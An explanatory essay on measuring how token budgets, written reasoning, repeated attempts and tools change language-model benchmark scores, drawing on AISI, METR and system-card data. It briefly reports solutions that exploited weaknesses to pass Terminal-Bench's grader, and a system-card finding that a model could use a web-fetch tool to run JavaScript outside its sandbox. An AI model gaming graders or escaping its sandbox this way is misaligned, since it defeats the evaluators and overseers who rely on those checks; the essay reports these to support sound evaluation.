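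Each of these human cases has a rough counterpart for language models:

| Human exam | Language model | What a gain may reflect | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Token budget | Finishing work that the limit used to cut off | Tokens measure the amount of text, not time |
| Scratch paper | Chain of thought | Keeping track of intermediate results | A person can also reason at length without writing |
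| Calculator or open book | Code and search tools | Ability with aids, or answers found ready-made | A web search may turn up the test's own answers |
| Retakes | Repeated attempts | Learning from earlier attempts, or more chances to be lucky | A model remembers an earlier attempt only if the harness shows it |
| Coaching | Training on the task format | Any of Messick's three outcomes | Outsiders may not know what the training included |
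| Option tricks | Option exploitation | Artifice | A model may pick up such patterns without anyone teaching them |

The comparison to coaching is weakest for inference-time methods. Coaching changes the student before the exam, whereas a larger token budget or a code tool leaves the model's weights unchanged and is more like a change in the exam rules. The closest inference-time equivalent to coaching is a prompt that teaches a method, like the fifty-page guide to beams.

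A model's real preparation happens in training, when its developer may include thousands of problems in a benchmark's format. Researchers can ask students which courses they took, but they often can't find out what a model was trained on. A method called train-before-test addresses this by training every model on the same practice data before comparing scores. The College Board did something similar for people when it produced a free booklet with advice and a full practice SAT. In a randomised trial, the booklet raised maths scores by about 8 points and had no clear effect on verbal scores.

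The sizes of the human effects don't carry over to models. An effect of 0.26 standard deviations describes a shift relative to the spread among students, and a handful of models has no comparable spread. People also stop gaining after a few retests, once they are familiar with the test, whereas a model can keep gaining from extra attempts if any success counts. The modest effect of an SAT course on students also doesn't make it likely that a code tool will have a modest effect on a model.

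The research designs are more useful, and some are easier to apply to models. The SAT researchers needed control groups because they couldn't give the same student the same exam with and without a course and erase her memory in between. An evaluator can run one model on the same questions with and without a tool, without either run affecting the other.

But a similar self-selection problem arises when developers choose the test conditions. In the two Humanity's Last Exam results, the better model was also tested under more generous conditions. Crediting the model with the whole rise in score would repeat the mistake in the coaching firms' advertisements.

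## Measuring the effect of reasoning length

An evaluator can measure how much a score depends on reasoning length by running one model on the same questions with several limits on that length. "Length" can mean how much the model writes before answering, or how long an agent works on a task over many calls to the model. More of either often raises scores, but on some tasks longer reasoning lowers them.

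### Why writing out steps can help

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If it has to answer immediately, it must do all its work on the problem within those layers. If it writes out its reasoning first, each new token becomes input for the next one, so the model can spread a long series of dependent steps over hundreds of tokens. The text also stores intermediate results, like the "11:40" in the earlier train example.

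This explanation may be incomplete. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) describes the mechanism as not fully understood and cites a proposal that writing also helps a model recall relevant information and bring it into its context.

Asking a model to reason can sometimes raise its score just by changing the format of its answers. Suppose a grader accepts only a number inside a box, and a model tends to write "the answer is 12" without one. If a prompt that asks for step-by-step work also makes the model use the box, its score will rise even though it solves no more problems. To check for this, the evaluator can grade every response twice, once strictly and once accepting a correct answer in any format. If the gain disappears under the lenient grading, it came from formatting.

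### What a chain-of-thought prompt adds

The gain from chain of thought is a model's accuracy with written reasoning minus its accuracy when answering directly, so its size depends on whether the direct answers also contain reasoning. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from reasoning in its "direct" answer.

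They then tested 29 open models on GSM8K, MATH-500's competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Each model answered every question in three ways: by reasoning step by step, by following a request to give only the final answer, and by giving a forced answer, for which the researchers wrote the opening words and limited the model to 16 more tokens.

Many models included working when asked to answer without it. On both mathematics benchmarks, 43% of the answers to this request ran past 16 tokens. On MATH-500, about two-thirds of these long answers contained a real reasoning step, and they were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were correct 17.7% of the time and chain-of-thought answers 46.9%.

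The most accurate model Ariel and colleagues tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model they ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, chain of thought improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones. Most of this difference can be explained by the model writing long answers to 79% of the questions even when asked not to. If those answers already had the full benefit of reasoning, only the other 21% could improve. The expected gain would then be roughly 21% of 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

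The 2.7 figure is the one to use when deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt. The 16.0 figure is a better estimate of what written reasoning contributes, though it may be too high, because a reply that someone else has begun can confuse a model. One of the 29 models behaved unusually when its reply was begun for it.

Switching from requested to forced answers also reversed which of two models gained more in about one pair in five. It also changed the apparent effect of showing a model five sample questions with bare answers. On GSM8K, these samples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when answers were requested and raised it by 2.9 points when they were forced. The samples had nearly stopped the models from reasoning unasked, so long answers fell from 44% to 4%.

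None of this measures what a chain-of-thought prompt adds when a model's reasoning mode is already on. The effect is probably small, since the model writes out its reasoning anyway. According to Ariel and colleagues, the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. For such models, measuring how the score changes with the reasoning budget is usually more practical.

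### The score as a function of the budget

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, define a curve for this purpose:

G(B) = E[U(B)]

Here B is the budget, U(B) is the score the model's output earns on a task under that budget, and E is the average over tasks and random variation between runs. Under this definition, the curve can stay flat or fall as the budget grows.

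The token budget doesn't fully describe a test, because a model can use 100,000 tokens on one long attempt, on ten complete attempts from which a rule picks an answer, or on a search that drops unpromising partial solutions. Hariri and colleagues point out that these methods fail differently. In a single long attempt, for example, a model can recover from an early misunderstanding only if it detects the mistake itself.

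*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) prompted reasoning models to skip their long thinking phase and make several short attempts instead. At similar token budgets, the short attempts usually did better on pass@k. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which favours many attempts over one careful one.

### The AI Security Institute's study

McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured such curves for strong recent models. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model worked on five benchmarks in the same simple harness. It attempted each task five times with feedback from the answer key and five times without.

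The researchers added earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity benchmarks. The first set of data covers ten models on 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to break into a small system and find a hidden string, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. The second covers five models on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

In the main experiment, the limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million tokens per run. Reasoning within each call was still capped at 16,000 tokens, so the larger budgets gave models more time to work and revise but did not let them think longer before each step. The next table compares scores at these limits with scores at typical published budgets, using the highest where published budgets vary. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

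| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
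| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are large but vary widely. The FrontierMath set has only 12 problems, so each one counts for 8.3 points and the average gain is fewer than two problems.

The gain on Terminal-Bench was small, but the tested budget was only about 1.4 times the typical one, and relative to that increase the score rose almost as steeply as on FrontierMath. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing.

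The size of a gain also depends on the starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports an increase of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, without specifying whether this means percentage points. Most of that increase occurs at budgets below the highest published ones, so it hardly shows in the table.

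### Reach, efficiency and reliability

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that older models couldn't, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens and so finishes more tasks within the limit. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three changes separately. They call a task "unlocked" if a model solves it in at least two separate runs, which excludes most lucky successes. Reach is the share of tasks a model unlocks. Reliability is the share of runs in which it solves an unlocked task, and efficiency is how few output tokens it needs to do so.

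Suppose an older model can solve 50 of 100 tasks and solves each of them in 60% of its runs, for a score of about 30%. A newer model that can solve 60 tasks, each in 80% of its runs, scores about 48%. With the older model's reliability, the newer model would have scored only 36%, so 12 of the 18 points gained depend on greater reliability.

In the AISI data, newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks analyzed (The Last Ones was excluded because it is a single task) and were more reliable on all but HealthBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, the newest model scored an estimated 19 points higher than the oldest in reach and 22 points higher in reliability. Efficiency improved less consistently. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens per solution as the oldest, but efficiency did not clearly change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last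 Exam.

Efficiency is hard to compare across models, because a model that can solve harder tasks will use more tokens on them and may look wasteful. When the researchers considered only tasks that every model could solve, they found much the same pattern.

### Drawing and reading a curve

Suppose an evaluator runs a model five times on each of 100 tasks, with a budget of 10 million tokens per run, counting everything the model reads and writes. For each successful run, the log shows how many tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score at any smaller budget is the share of the 500 runs that had succeeded within it, so one set of long runs produces the whole curve of score against budget. The horizontal axis should be logarithmic, so that each doubling of the budget covers the same distance.

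This method has two drawbacks. A model that knew it had only 1 million tokens might have worked differently, so the left part of the curve may be too low. A few separate runs with a smaller limit stated in the prompt will show whether this matters. The curve also can't fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves this way, but when they instead scored each run without feedback by its first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

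The evaluator should then mark the limit on the graph and record how many runs hit it. In the AISI tests without feedback, 34.5% of Terminal-Bench runs used up their budget, compared with 1.9% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly all the other runs on the exam ended because the model kept submitting the same answer, so a higher limit alone would have made little difference to them.

Evaluators should compare models at the same token budget, and preferably at several. If model A scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, and model B scores 35% and 60%, then A is better on the smaller budget and B on the larger. Comparing A's 45% with B's 35% wouldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the budget. Equal token budgets can still cost different amounts, since developers charge different prices per token.

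To see whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues calculate its slope at the limit:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold increase in the token budget. If the model scores 61% at 5 million tokens and 62% at 10 million, the slope is 1/log₁₀(2), or about 3.3 points. The researchers treat a slope below 1 point as nearly flat, so this curve is still rising. If the slope stayed the same, the model would score about 63% at 20 million tokens.

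The threshold of 1 point is strict for a test of this size. In the example, the rise from 61% to 62% comes from five runs out of 500, and all five could be attempts at the same task. Two late successes would put the slope above 1. An evaluator should therefore check how many different tasks contribute to the rise before concluding that a larger budget would help.

By this measure, all six models on Terminal-Bench and all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the typical budget. A model with a flat curve may not have reached its best possible performance, because a different harness or way of working might raise its score again.

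### What a rising curve shows

A model's score may rise with the reasoning limit because the tasks take a lot of work and a shorter limit hid what the model could do. It may also rise because the model tries one answer after another until something passes, and these two cases can look the same on a graph.

The Last Ones is a fairly clear case of hidden ability. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Many steps depend on earlier ones, so a model is unlikely to complete it by guessing. The oldest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off at a low score, so a large token budget was not enough by itself.

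The results on Humanity's Last Exam are less clear. The gain was 15.5 points when models got feedback from the answer key after each submission, and 8.3 when they didn't. The models had no tools on this benchmark, so they had little to check their answers against. Even the 8.3 points may include some luck, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. Newer models gained little more than older ones from each tenfold increase, whereas on the capture-the-flag tasks they gained much more. The similar gains could also reflect luck, since extra guesses might well help old and new models about equally, but six models are too few to be sure.

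*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that extra length helps when the model explores different approaches and has a reliable way to judge them, but does not improve results by itself. Whether such a search counts as ability depends on which ability is being claimed. A programmer can run tests until the code passes, so a model that does the same is showing a useful skill. Using an answer key to pick the right one of ten diagnoses does not show a comparable medical skill, because a doctor has no answer key.

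An evaluator can look for brute force by scoring only the final answer, which removes the credit for correct answers that the model later abandoned. The evaluator can also give a much weaker model the same budget. If its score rises just as steeply, the task probably rewards repeated guessing. Reading some of the late successes can also help show whether they build on the earlier work.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

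A fixed token budget affects long tasks most. For 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person would need with the fewest tokens any tested model had needed to solve each task. The software tasks came from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task, though it varied considerably.

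AISI describes the relation between tokens and human time as a power law with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. The rise from thousands to millions of tokens fits better if human time grows as tokens to that power, because an hour-long task would then need 60 to about 350 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. If tokens instead grow as human time to that power, the hour-long task would need only 18 to 60 times as many, which doesn't fit the rise.

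A low token limit can make a model look unable to do longer tasks, because those run out of tokens first. AISI summarises results on its cybersecurity tasks as time horizons. A model's horizon is how long a human would take on the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models in AISI's data, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours at 50 million. The trend in horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Reports of a time horizon should therefore state the token budget, as AISI does in its estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% success rate on 16-minute tasks "with 2.5M tokens per task".

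Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that token use can rise because models are doing larger tasks or because they are spending more relative to the work done. Suppose a model spends $5 on a task that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor spends $50 on a task that would cost $1,000. Both spend 5% of the human cost, so the successor is just doing a larger task. If it needed $500 for that task, its success would depend partly on spending a much larger share of the human cost. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but his graphs use invented data to illustrate the idea.

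The philosopher Toby Ord replied that METR's measurements look different from those graphs. For some models, the length of task they could complete at first grew much faster than spending, perhaps as the fifth power of spending, and the curves of several OpenAI models crossed. Greenblatt answered that METR's curves come from stopping long runs early, so they probably understate what a model could do if it worked within a small budget from the start. Ord also noted that METR's total spending per model is a poor guide to the cost of its best performance, because some runs continued long after the score had levelled off.

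### When longer reasoning lowers scores

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) introduces tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant statements about probability. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

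The effect depended on the model and the task. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable on the fruit questions, and models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks such as GSM8K. The researchers designed their tasks to bring out this weakness, so the results don't show how common it is.

Gema and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They asked models for more or less reasoning, and they also had each model answer a question five times and compared its shortest answers with its longest. On fruit questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest.

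Comparing short and long answers can't show that length caused the errors. As *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) explains, a model that starts on the right path may finish quickly, while one that starts badly writes more as it tries to recover. In that case, the mistake would cause the long answer. On logic puzzles, Gema and colleagues found that accuracy fell consistently with longer reasoning when models chose their own length, but results were mixed when the researchers asked for more reasoning. One would expect this difference if bad starts caused part of the decline.

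The same caution applies to *Lost in the Noise* (2026), which also sorted five answers per question by length. When the prompts contained misleading material, longer answers were less accurate for every model and benchmark tested. Without that material, longer answers were more accurate on two of the four benchmarks.

Other researchers have looked for the point in a single run where a model goes wrong. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut off a model's reasoning after each line and made it answer immediately. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3 scored 37.0% with no reasoning and 55.8% with its normal reasoning. If it had stopped the first time its answer was correct, it would have scored 77.9%.

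That last figure overstates what better stopping could achieve, because the stopping points were chosen using the answer key. On a four-option question, a model that keeps switching answers at random will eventually reach the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their tests with images, models lost a correct answer more often on questions without options (24%) than on multiple-choice questions (11%), the opposite of what chance would suggest. But a model that alternates between two plausible answers can reach the right one by luck in either format. When the researchers used a rule that doesn't need the answer key, stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%.

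*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) compares average accuracy at different points in the reasoning, which is less sensitive to a single lucky answer. For six open models, accuracy at the end of the reasoning was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. That gap may also overstate the loss, since the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be partly due to luck.

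Many of these results come from older or smaller models, but more effort can still lower a current model's score. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort. An evaluator should therefore test several effort settings and grade the model's final answer. When reporting the best setting, it is safer to choose it using half of the questions and report its score on the other half, because it may have scored highest partly by chance.

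## Accounting for repeated attempts

A larger token budget can also let a model attempt the same question several times. The evaluator then needs a rule for turning several answers into one score, and the choice of rule can change the result by tens of points.

### Four scores from the same answers

Repeated attempts can be scored by their average, by majority vote, or by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. In a fourth method, best-of-n, a checker such as a second model picks one of the n attempts.

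A system settles on one answer before grading if it makes a single attempt, takes a vote among several attempts, or uses a checker to choose one. Pass@k instead gives credit if any of the k attempts matches the answer key, so the score applies to a user who can tell which attempt is right.

Hariri and colleagues had Qwen3-30B, an open model, answer 120 competition mathematics problems 80 times each, then applied all four rules to the same answers.

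| Score | What picks out the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (average) | Nothing | 75.6% |
| Majority vote | Agreement among the model's answers | 78.3% |
| Best of 80, by probability of the whole response | The model's own probabilities | 77.5% |
| Best of 80, by average log-probability per token | The model's own probabilities | 65.8% |
| Any of 80 correct | The answer key | 91.7% |

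Every row uses the same answers, so the differences come entirely from the scoring rule. Voting gained only 2.8 of the 16.1 points between a single attempt and pass@80, and one method of picking the best response scored lower than a single attempt. The model got all 80 attempts right on 43.3% of the problems.

### How well votes and checkers choose

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that as votes are added, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches a limit set by how often the model gives each answer. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. If the wrong answers are scattered, so that each is given less than 30% of the time, the right answer wins with enough votes.

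In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how far the accuracy of methods that select one answer can fall below pass@k. When they raised the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B's pass@k on the MATH benchmark rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Over the same range, the voting or scoring method that improved most went from 40.5% to 41.4%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, measured such gaps on 183 disaster-response tasks, in which a model has to choose tools and connect them into a plan. In each of their tests, the model found a correct plan but the vote chose another on 10–19% of the tasks. The researchers examined 60 of these cases, and in 57 the winning plan had a real error, such as the wrong tool, so an overly strict answer key could explain at most three. A checker given the tools'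 specifications corrected 90 wrong votes but overturned 175 right ones. Both models in the study were small, so stronger checkers may do better.

Chen and colleagues also found that a tree-search method's gain over independent attempts came from its prompt rather than the search. Tree search produced correct plans on 153 tasks, compared with 139 for independent attempts. When the independent attempts used the tree search's prompt, they produced correct plans on 154.

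Checkers seem to do better when they can inspect and run the finished work. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used five recorded runs on each of 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. At least one run had passed on 86 of the tasks. The paper's checker ranked a passing run first on 80 tasks, while a checker that used the same model but only read the transcripts did so on 74. These counts include tasks where a passing run tied for first, so a system that has to submit one run would sometimes pick a failing one from the tie.

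### Calculating pass@k

An evaluator could estimate pass@5 by making five attempts at each question and checking whether any succeeded, but the result would depend heavily on chance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives a better estimator, which uses a larger number of samples:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples, c is the number that are correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If 2 of 10 samples are correct, there are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 56 of these contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all questions.

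Calculating the chance of at least one success in five attempts directly from the success rate in ten samples gives a result that is too low on average. For 2 successes out of 10, this shortcut gives 1 − 0.8⁵, or 0.67, which would be correct if the model's true rate were known to be 20%, but ten samples give only a rough estimate of that rate. If the true rate is 20% and the evaluator repeatedly draws ten samples, the shortcut gives 0.59 on average. The estimator gives 0.67 on average, although any one set of ten may give a higher or lower figure.

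The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply if the harness shows the model its earlier answers. The number of samples, n, should also be well above k, because with n = k the estimate for each question can only be 0 or 1. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against counting one program's passed test cases as separate attempts.

### What guessing adds

A model that guesses at random on four-option questions gets 25% of them right. With five independent tries per question, it gets at least one right answer on 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of the questions, almost the same as the 0.78 in the example above. A majority vote over the five guesses would still be right only 25% of the time, and so would an answer picked from them by a checker that knows nothing about the subject.

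Hariri and colleagues' results on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, show how misleading pass@k can be. The open model gpt-oss-20b, at high effort, averaged 45.0% on single attempts and 81.9% when one correct answer in 80 attempts was enough. Most SuperGPQA questions have ten options, so a random guesser would score above 99.9% with 80 attempts and appear to beat the model.

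For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k results. Evaluators can also use repetition to remove lucky guesses. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) does this by requiring consistently correct answers. A random guesser has about a one in ten million chance of getting a five-option question right ten times out of ten. But a model that always picks the same letter when it doesn't know will be right all ten times if that letter happens to be correct, so evaluators should shuffle the options between attempts.

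Models can also guess correctly on questions without answer options, though this is less likely. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of MATH problems in one attempt and 57% when one correct answer in 10,000 attempts was enough. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so some of these successes were probably lucky. On programming problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely, every Pythia model scored zero even after 10,000 attempts, though Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training.

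Reading the reasoning behind rare successes can help show whether they were lucky. Brown and colleagues examined 105 correct answers by Llama-3-8B to grade-school word problems and found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, including most of the answers to problems that the model rarely solved. They did not check Pythia's answers in the same way.

### Resubmission and parallel attempts in the AISI study

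In the AISI study of token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues also measured what models gained by submitting more than one answer. The first two columns of figures below show how many points the score rose from the first submission to the end of the run, where any correct submission counted. The last two compare one long run with ten separate runs that together use the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Resubmission gain, no feedback | Resubmission gain, oracle feedback | One long run | Any of ten shorter runs |
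|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The researchers removed multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam so that models couldn't try each option in turn, but oracle feedback still made the biggest difference on that benchmark. The reported gains imply that models got about 24% of the questions right with their first submission, and that this rose to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark on which feedback clearly improved the success rate.

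Models also seem to search differently on the exam, where they needed 12 or 13 submissions to achieve 90% of their gain, compared with three on FrontierMath and HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues describe this process as mostly a series of short answer attempts.

The 9.3 points without feedback also depend on the answer key. Suppose a question asks for the year of a discovery, and a model submits 1912, then 1913, then 1914. It gets credit if any of these is right, but a user given all three dates wouldn't know which to believe. Crediting any correct submission overstates the ability of a model that can't identify its correct answer.

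Scoring only the first or last submission removes this advantage, which is why it lowered most scores. SWE-Bench Pro scores apparently did not drop when only the last submission counted, because models that reached a correct fix kept it, but they were 12.7 points lower when only the first counted. Being able to run the code may have helped models recognise a correct fix. A small pilot also suggested that using a model as a checker could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

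Splitting the tokens among ten runs helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, the two benchmarks without tools. Their tasks may be short enough that a tenth of the budget allows a full attempt. But models are also least able to check their answers on these benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from lucky answers that can be identified as correct only with the answer key. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

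Grading errors can also add to the gain, since every attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to be marked correct. This hardly matters on Humanity's Last Exam, where McFadyen and colleagues compared their judge model with two stronger ones and found that it had accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers. On HealthBench, the judge scored 17% of the submissions too high by more than 0.2 on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, and a similar share too low. The researchers argue that these errors cancel out on average. But when any success among ten runs counts, errors in the model's favour can raise the result while most of the others have no effect, so part of the 28-point gain on HealthBench may be noise.

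### When extra attempts show ability

Extra attempts show usable ability when the task itself provides a way to check them, such as running code or verifying a proof by computer, but they inflate the score when only the answer key can identify the right attempt. McFadyen and colleagues also consider oracle feedback most realistic where such checks already exist, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

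The check used to pick a correct answer from repeated attempts has to be one that the user would have. Brown and colleagues raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, and they treat the benchmark's unit tests as an automatic check. But someone who reports a bug often has no test that shows whether a fix works. Without one, they would need another way to choose among the 250 proposed fixes, so 56% is an upper limit on what they would get.

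Checks can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. If a check wrongly accepts 2% of bad answers, it has an 18% chance of accepting at least one of ten bad answers. Some submissions exploit such weaknesses, and Sun and colleagues report finding solutions that did this to pass Terminal-Bench's own grader.

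The safest approach is to have the system choose one answer, using only what a user would have, and grade that answer. The token count should include all the attempts and any checker used to choose among them. Suppose a model solves 40% of programming tasks in a single attempt and 70% in at least one of ten attempts. If it runs its own tests on the ten programs and submits a correct one on 62% of tasks, 22 of the 30 extra percentage points are available to a user. If the tasks are medical diagnoses with the same two rates, and a majority vote is correct on 43%, only three of the 30 points are available.

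### Pass@k in safety tests

A safety tester may reply that pass@k still shows what a model can achieve, and that an attacker needs to succeed only once. This is a good argument for tasks like breaking into a computer network, where the attacker can retry and see whether an attempt worked. McFadyen and colleagues also consider high-budget results informative about what well-resourced actors could achieve.

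The value of k should then be the number of attempts an attacker could feasibly make and check. Ten thousand attempts may be realistic against a copy of a program on the attacker's own computer, but not against a live network where failed attempts raise an alarm. If checking an attempt takes a week in a laboratory, even ten may be too many.

A high pass@k also needs a baseline because, as Brown and colleagues point out, any model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing would eventually solve every problem with unlimited attempts. As with a larger token budget, a much weaker model tested under the same conditions can provide that baseline. Reports should give the single-attempt score alongside pass@k, because further training can raise one and lower the other, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes.

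## Measuring what tools add

When a model solves more problems with a tool than without it, the evaluator still has to find out how the tool helped. A model can gain the same number of points by checking a calculation in Python as by finding the answer key with a search engine.

### What a tool can contribute

Suppose a question asks how far a steel beam will sag under a certain load. With a code tool, the model can evaluate the formula exactly and check the result by calculating the sag a different way. With a search tool, it can look up the stiffness of that grade of steel, but it may also find a web page that contains the question and its answer.

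Whether calculating, checking and looking up facts count as ability depends on the claim being made, as it did with the code interpreter. But copying the answer doesn't show how the model would do on a new beam, so it is a test-taking strategy under almost any claim.

A model may also use a tool for something other than its stated purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an internal test of a tool that could fetch any web address. A model could use it to send JavaScript to public web services and run the code outside the sandbox. Anthropic then restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation. Evaluators who want to measure the effect of search alone should check the logs for such workarounds.

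### Scores with and without tools

The same system card, dated 1 September 2026, gives scores with and without tools on three benchmarks. One of them, Chartography, has 100 tasks on specialised charts such as wind roses and contour maps. The last column, calculated from Anthropic's figures, is the gain from tools divided by the points the model missed without them.

| Benchmark | Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain (points) | Share of missed points |
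|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| ArXivMath | Mythos 5.1 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 | 29% |
| Chartography | Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 | 76% |
| Chartography | Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 | 75% |
| Chartography | Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 | 76% |

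Fable 5.1's scores on Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools allow a fairly clean comparison. Both runs had a cap of one million total tokens and neither used context compaction, so most of the 4.1-point difference probably comes from the tools. But the model got search and code together, so the scores can't show which of them helped. On ArXivMath, Mythos 5.1 attempted 49 problems four times each and got five more of the 196 answers right with tools, which could easily be chance.

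On Chartography, the tools were an image cropper and a container that held the image file and standard software libraries. The weakest model gained the most points from the tools, but each of the three recovered about three-quarters of the points it had missed without them. The tools also reduced Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 from 13.0 points to 3.2. The 13.0-point lead is relevant to claims about reading charts by eye, and the 3.2-point lead to claims about extracting numbers from charts with software.

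Competition mathematics now leaves little room to measure a tool's effect. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad.

Many published pairs of scores with and without tools also differ in more than the tools. On Phan and colleagues' exam, an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Its run with tools allowed up to 3 million tokens in total, with compaction every 50,000. The gain of 7.9 points is nearly twice Fable 5.1's, but the larger budget may explain some of the difference. On GDP.pdf, a set of 100 real-world tasks involving PDF files, thezvi gives Fable 5's score as 29.8%, 72.7% with an internal harness, and 87.6% with Python tools. If the Python run also used that harness, the tools added only 14.9 of the 57.8 points between the first and last scores.

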